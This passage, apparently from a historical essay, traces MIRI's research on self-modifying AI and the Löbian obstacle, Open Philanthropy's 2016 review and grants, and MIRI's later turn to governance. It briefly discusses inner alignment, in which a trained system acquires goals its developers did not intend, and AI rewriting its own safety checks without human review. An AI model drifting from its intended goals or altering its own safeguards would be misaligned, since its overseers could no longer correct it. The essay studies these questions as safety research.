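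Steinhardt thought that an AI that blindly reused whatever had worked 10,000 times would be too fragile to work well in the first place. He said that brains keep working when they lose a part, and Yudkowsky replied that brains can't edit their own code.

Amodei asked whether a safe AI could contain a statistically trained vision system. Yudkowsky had no objection if the method was well understood and the system only supplied beliefs, without deciding how the AI should change itself. Today's AI agents usually lack this division, because a single trained network both forms the beliefs and chooses the actions.

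In another online exchange that year, Steinhardt compared the worry about Löb's theorem to the mistaken idea that undecidability makes it impossible to analyse programs. He argued that an AI can pick rewrites that are easy to check, and that it could insist on a proof that each one is safe. Fallenstein agreed that undecidability in general was irrelevant, and said that MIRI's work began with that insistence on proof.

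A difficulty arises when AIs design their own successors over many generations. The people who build the first AI can't examine the millionth one, which a far cleverer system will have designed, so they have to argue that it will be safe because every AI in the chain builds only safe successors. The first AI needs the same argument about its own successors, but Löb's theorem prevents it from using that argument.

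Steinhardt's deeper objection was that MIRI had no concrete example of a system with this problem, and that human reasoning didn't seem to have it. Fallenstein accepted the point about human reasoning but thought it too unreliable for the job. She imagined a copy of Steinhardt's brain in a computer, trying to become superintelligent through billions of small changes. She expected the copy either to lose its values or to stop early for lack of confidence, unless it used formally checked proofs. Steinhardt thought something closer to human reasoning could probably be made safe enough, but neither of them had any evidence about a mind that had changed itself so many times.

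Another commenter described a cake-baking robot with a safety module that vetoes any plan that might lead the robot to press a button and kill a puppy. If the robot could rewrite its own code, the module would presumably let it replace a slow sorting method with a faster one, because the module could check that both methods give the same results. The hard case for MIRI was a rewrite of the safety module itself.

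A blunter objection in the same discussion was that experts in AI and program verification had mostly ignored the Löbian obstacle, so MIRI might be wrong about its importance. Someone from MIRI replied that the institute hadn't tried very hard to reach these experts and didn't expect them to be interested, since strongly self-modifying systems were at least 15 years away.

### Goertzel's fixed outer structure

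Ben Goertzel, who had criticised proof-based AI in the 2004 mailing-list debate, wanted to protect an AI's goals by keeping part of the AI fixed. His blog post *Chinese Parent Theorem* (2010) describes a fixed "metaprogram" that divides the AI's effort among improvements to its other parts, such as the one that makes predictions. A goal evaluator, the "Chinese parent" of the title, judges the results, and one of the goals is to preserve this whole arrangement.

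Goertzel thought one could very likely prove that the AI would preserve its goal, provided that the goal evaluator worked correctly and nobody interfered with the hardware, but he hadn't written the proof. He also accepted that such an AI could not rewrite certain key parts of itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine involves a similar compromise because its testing program is fixed.

Fallenstein and Soares quoted Goertzel's aim of creating an AI that is probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive, and they presented their proof-based agent as one way to reach it. They disagreed with him more about the method than about the aim.

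Goertzel's *Metagoals Endowing* (2024) uses fixed-point theorems about probabilistic models of the AI to try to keep its goals stable. One of these, the contraction mapping theorem, applies to a step that brings any two points closer together by at least a fixed factor. Repeating such a step leads toward the same final point from any starting point. If an AI's rewrites of itself changed its goals in this way, the goals would settle instead of drifting. The paper only sketches its proofs, and someone would still have to build an AI whose rewrites behave this way and lead to goals that people want.

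### Open Philanthropy's review

By 2016 MIRI had moved on from proof-seeking agents to broader work on ideal reasoning, which it called Agent Foundations. Open Philanthropy was considering a large grant and found the work hard to judge, so it organised a review. Open Philanthropy describes the design:

- MIRI submitted five recent results. Four were about logical uncertainty, and the other was Fallenstein and Kumar's software for reasoning about a proof system inside itself.
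- Four technical advisers took part: Christiano, Steinhardt, Amodei and Christopher Olah. Two of them read each of the first four papers.
- Eight outside reviewers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student, also assessed the papers.
- The fifth result, logical induction, was still confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy reviewed it.
- Dewey spent about 100 further hours trying to understand the research agenda and its relevance to safety.

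Most reviewers thought the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with the main exception of Fallenstein and Kumar's paper. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

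Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years. It gave $500,000 instead, despite "strong reservations", partly because its own assessment might be wrong and few others had worked on the problem for so long. It also credited MIRI with describing early and in detail how hard it would be to give an AI the right goals.

Some of the reviewers had already formed views on MIRI's approach. Steinhardt and Amodei had argued against it in 2013, and Christiano had helped develop it. At Open Philanthropy's request, the sample of papers favoured newer staff, and no outside reviewer assessed the result MIRI considered its most impressive. But the outside academics were also unimpressed by most of the other papers.

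In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) published MIRI's reply to the reviews, along with predictions he had made before them. He expected most of the outside reviews to be lukewarm and gave Fallenstein and Kumar's paper a 10% chance of a good one.

Soares conceded that practical AI would almost certainly not be based on logic, and that good probabilistic reasoning probably wouldn't have the same trouble with self-trust. MIRI used logic because mathematicians had no better tool for handling claims such as "this program outputs 7". One adviser suggested adding axioms so that an agent could approve a long but finite chain of successors. Soares answered that MIRI was looking for things nobody would know how to do even with a computer the size of Jupiter, not refusing to pick a big number for the chain's length. MIRI treated the trouble with self-reference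 as a symptom of a deeper gap in the theory.

The same adviser expected real AI to rely mainly on rules of thumb and to use logic only where it helped. Soares replied that if a rule of thumb approximates something that wouldn't work, it probably won't work well either. That is reasonable when the rule approximates an ideal, but a rule engineers find by trial and error may not approximate anything they could write down.

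Soares thought he and the advisers really disagreed about two other things. He was more pessimistic about making a very capable AI safe without understanding the principles behind its reasoning, and more hopeful that basic research could influence which kind of AI came first. That hope has not come true so far, since today's leading systems are large trained networks whose reasoning nobody designed step by step.

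### Dewey's estimate

In 2017 Dewey explained the doubts at greater length and estimated a chance of about 10% that MIRI's theory, once mature, would significantly help people build safe AI. Two considerations brought the figure down to about 20%. Dewey knew of no case in which a complete axiomatic description of an AI system had helped anyone fix or avoid a problem in it. AIXI, the closest thing to such a description, had had little practical use, although two accomplished researchers called it a source of inspiration. The theory also had few strong supporters among AI researchers, even among those who took the risks seriously.

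The estimate fell to 10% because Dewey thought another approach, largely Christiano's, was more promising. In that approach, developers would train an AI to reason in ways that match human examples or win human approval. Even a rough model of human judgement would be enough for the AI to know that people don't want to be killed.

Soares replied that basic theory helps people understand a whole class of systems, as the work of Turing, Shannon and Bayes did, though it seldom prevents a particular failure. He also warned that small early choices can be hard to undo. In the early 1970s the designers of the programming language C chose to mark the end of a text with a special character instead of storing its length, and that choice was still causing security holes decades later.

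One reader suspected that Christiano's approach looked better only because fewer people had criticised it. Christiano answered that his proposals were concrete enough to criticise, and that MIRI's approach would have many of the same problems. For example, nobody knew how to make either a trained network or a Solomonoff-style predictor reliable in unfamiliar situations.

Another reader compared MIRI's work to temporal logic, which engineers use to design software in which several processes share the same data. They can use it to state precisely that a process that asks for the data will eventually get it. Temporal logic doesn't describe the whole program, but it helps engineers avoid designs in which two processes wait for each other forever. A theory of ideal reasoning could be useful in the same way without describing a complete AI. This is perhaps the best answer to Dewey's first doubt,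 though an example from AI would make it more convincing.

Dewey still thought a 10% chance justified some funding for the research, since hardly anyone else would pay for it. MIRI seemed to be about the right size for the work.

### What became of the programme

Open Philanthropy soon gave MIRI much more money. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support (2017)* announced $3.75 million over three years, and a 2019 grant added about $2.65 million over two years. One critic had bet $1,000 that Open Philanthropy's next assessment of MIRI would be no more favourable than its first, and he lost. However, the grants were for general support, so they don't show that Open Philanthropy had come to accept the theory.

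MIRI's priorities were changing too. It added a research agenda on machine learning in 2016, and it dates a shift to "engineering-heavy" research to 2017–2020. MIRI's *2018 Update* said the institute would no longer share its results by default, so outsiders know less about this period. That year MIRI was still promising a paper by Soares on tiling agents, and it also announced a paper on "inner alignment", the problem that a trained system may acquire goals other than the ones its developers trained it for.

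That second topic was closer to the field's later work. As trained networks became more capable, most alignment researchers came to study them directly, through human feedback, behavioural tests and attempts to work out what happens inside them.

MIRI (2024) reports that it began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and turned to public awareness and governance in 2023. The *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that MIRI had become more pessimistic about anyone solving the alignment problem in time, and somewhat more hopeful about international agreements to halt frontier AI. At the end of June 2024, the Agent Foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, left MIRI to continue its work independently.

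MIRI gave time as the reason and didn't say that the theory was mistaken. The success of trained networks doesn't settle whether it was. That success has made the advisers' unfavourable scenario, in which deep learning produces advanced AI first, look much more likely than it did in 2016. But no trained network has yet made a long series of deep changes to itself without people checking the results, which is the case that worried Yudkowsky and Fallenstein.

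A small number of people still work on these questions. Demski and colleagues published theorems about trusting a successor in 2025, to find out when an agent would not choose to rewrite itself even though it can't predict its later choices. Wyeth, Hutter and others study ideal agents that are part of the world they reason about, as any real AI would be. At the Alignment Research Center, researchers interested in estimates without proof have developed methods for predicting what a neural network will do.

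Fallenstein predicted in 2013 that future AIs would not mind the tedious work of formal verification, and Claude's proofs about software libraries have confirmed this. But nobody has proved anything comparable about the goals of a large trained network, and it isn't clear how to state such a theorem.

Yudkowsky's 2013 post also still has readers. In June 2026 somebody linked to it from a post about the safety of continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its release. Such a model changes a little with everything it learns, and its developers can't test every version.
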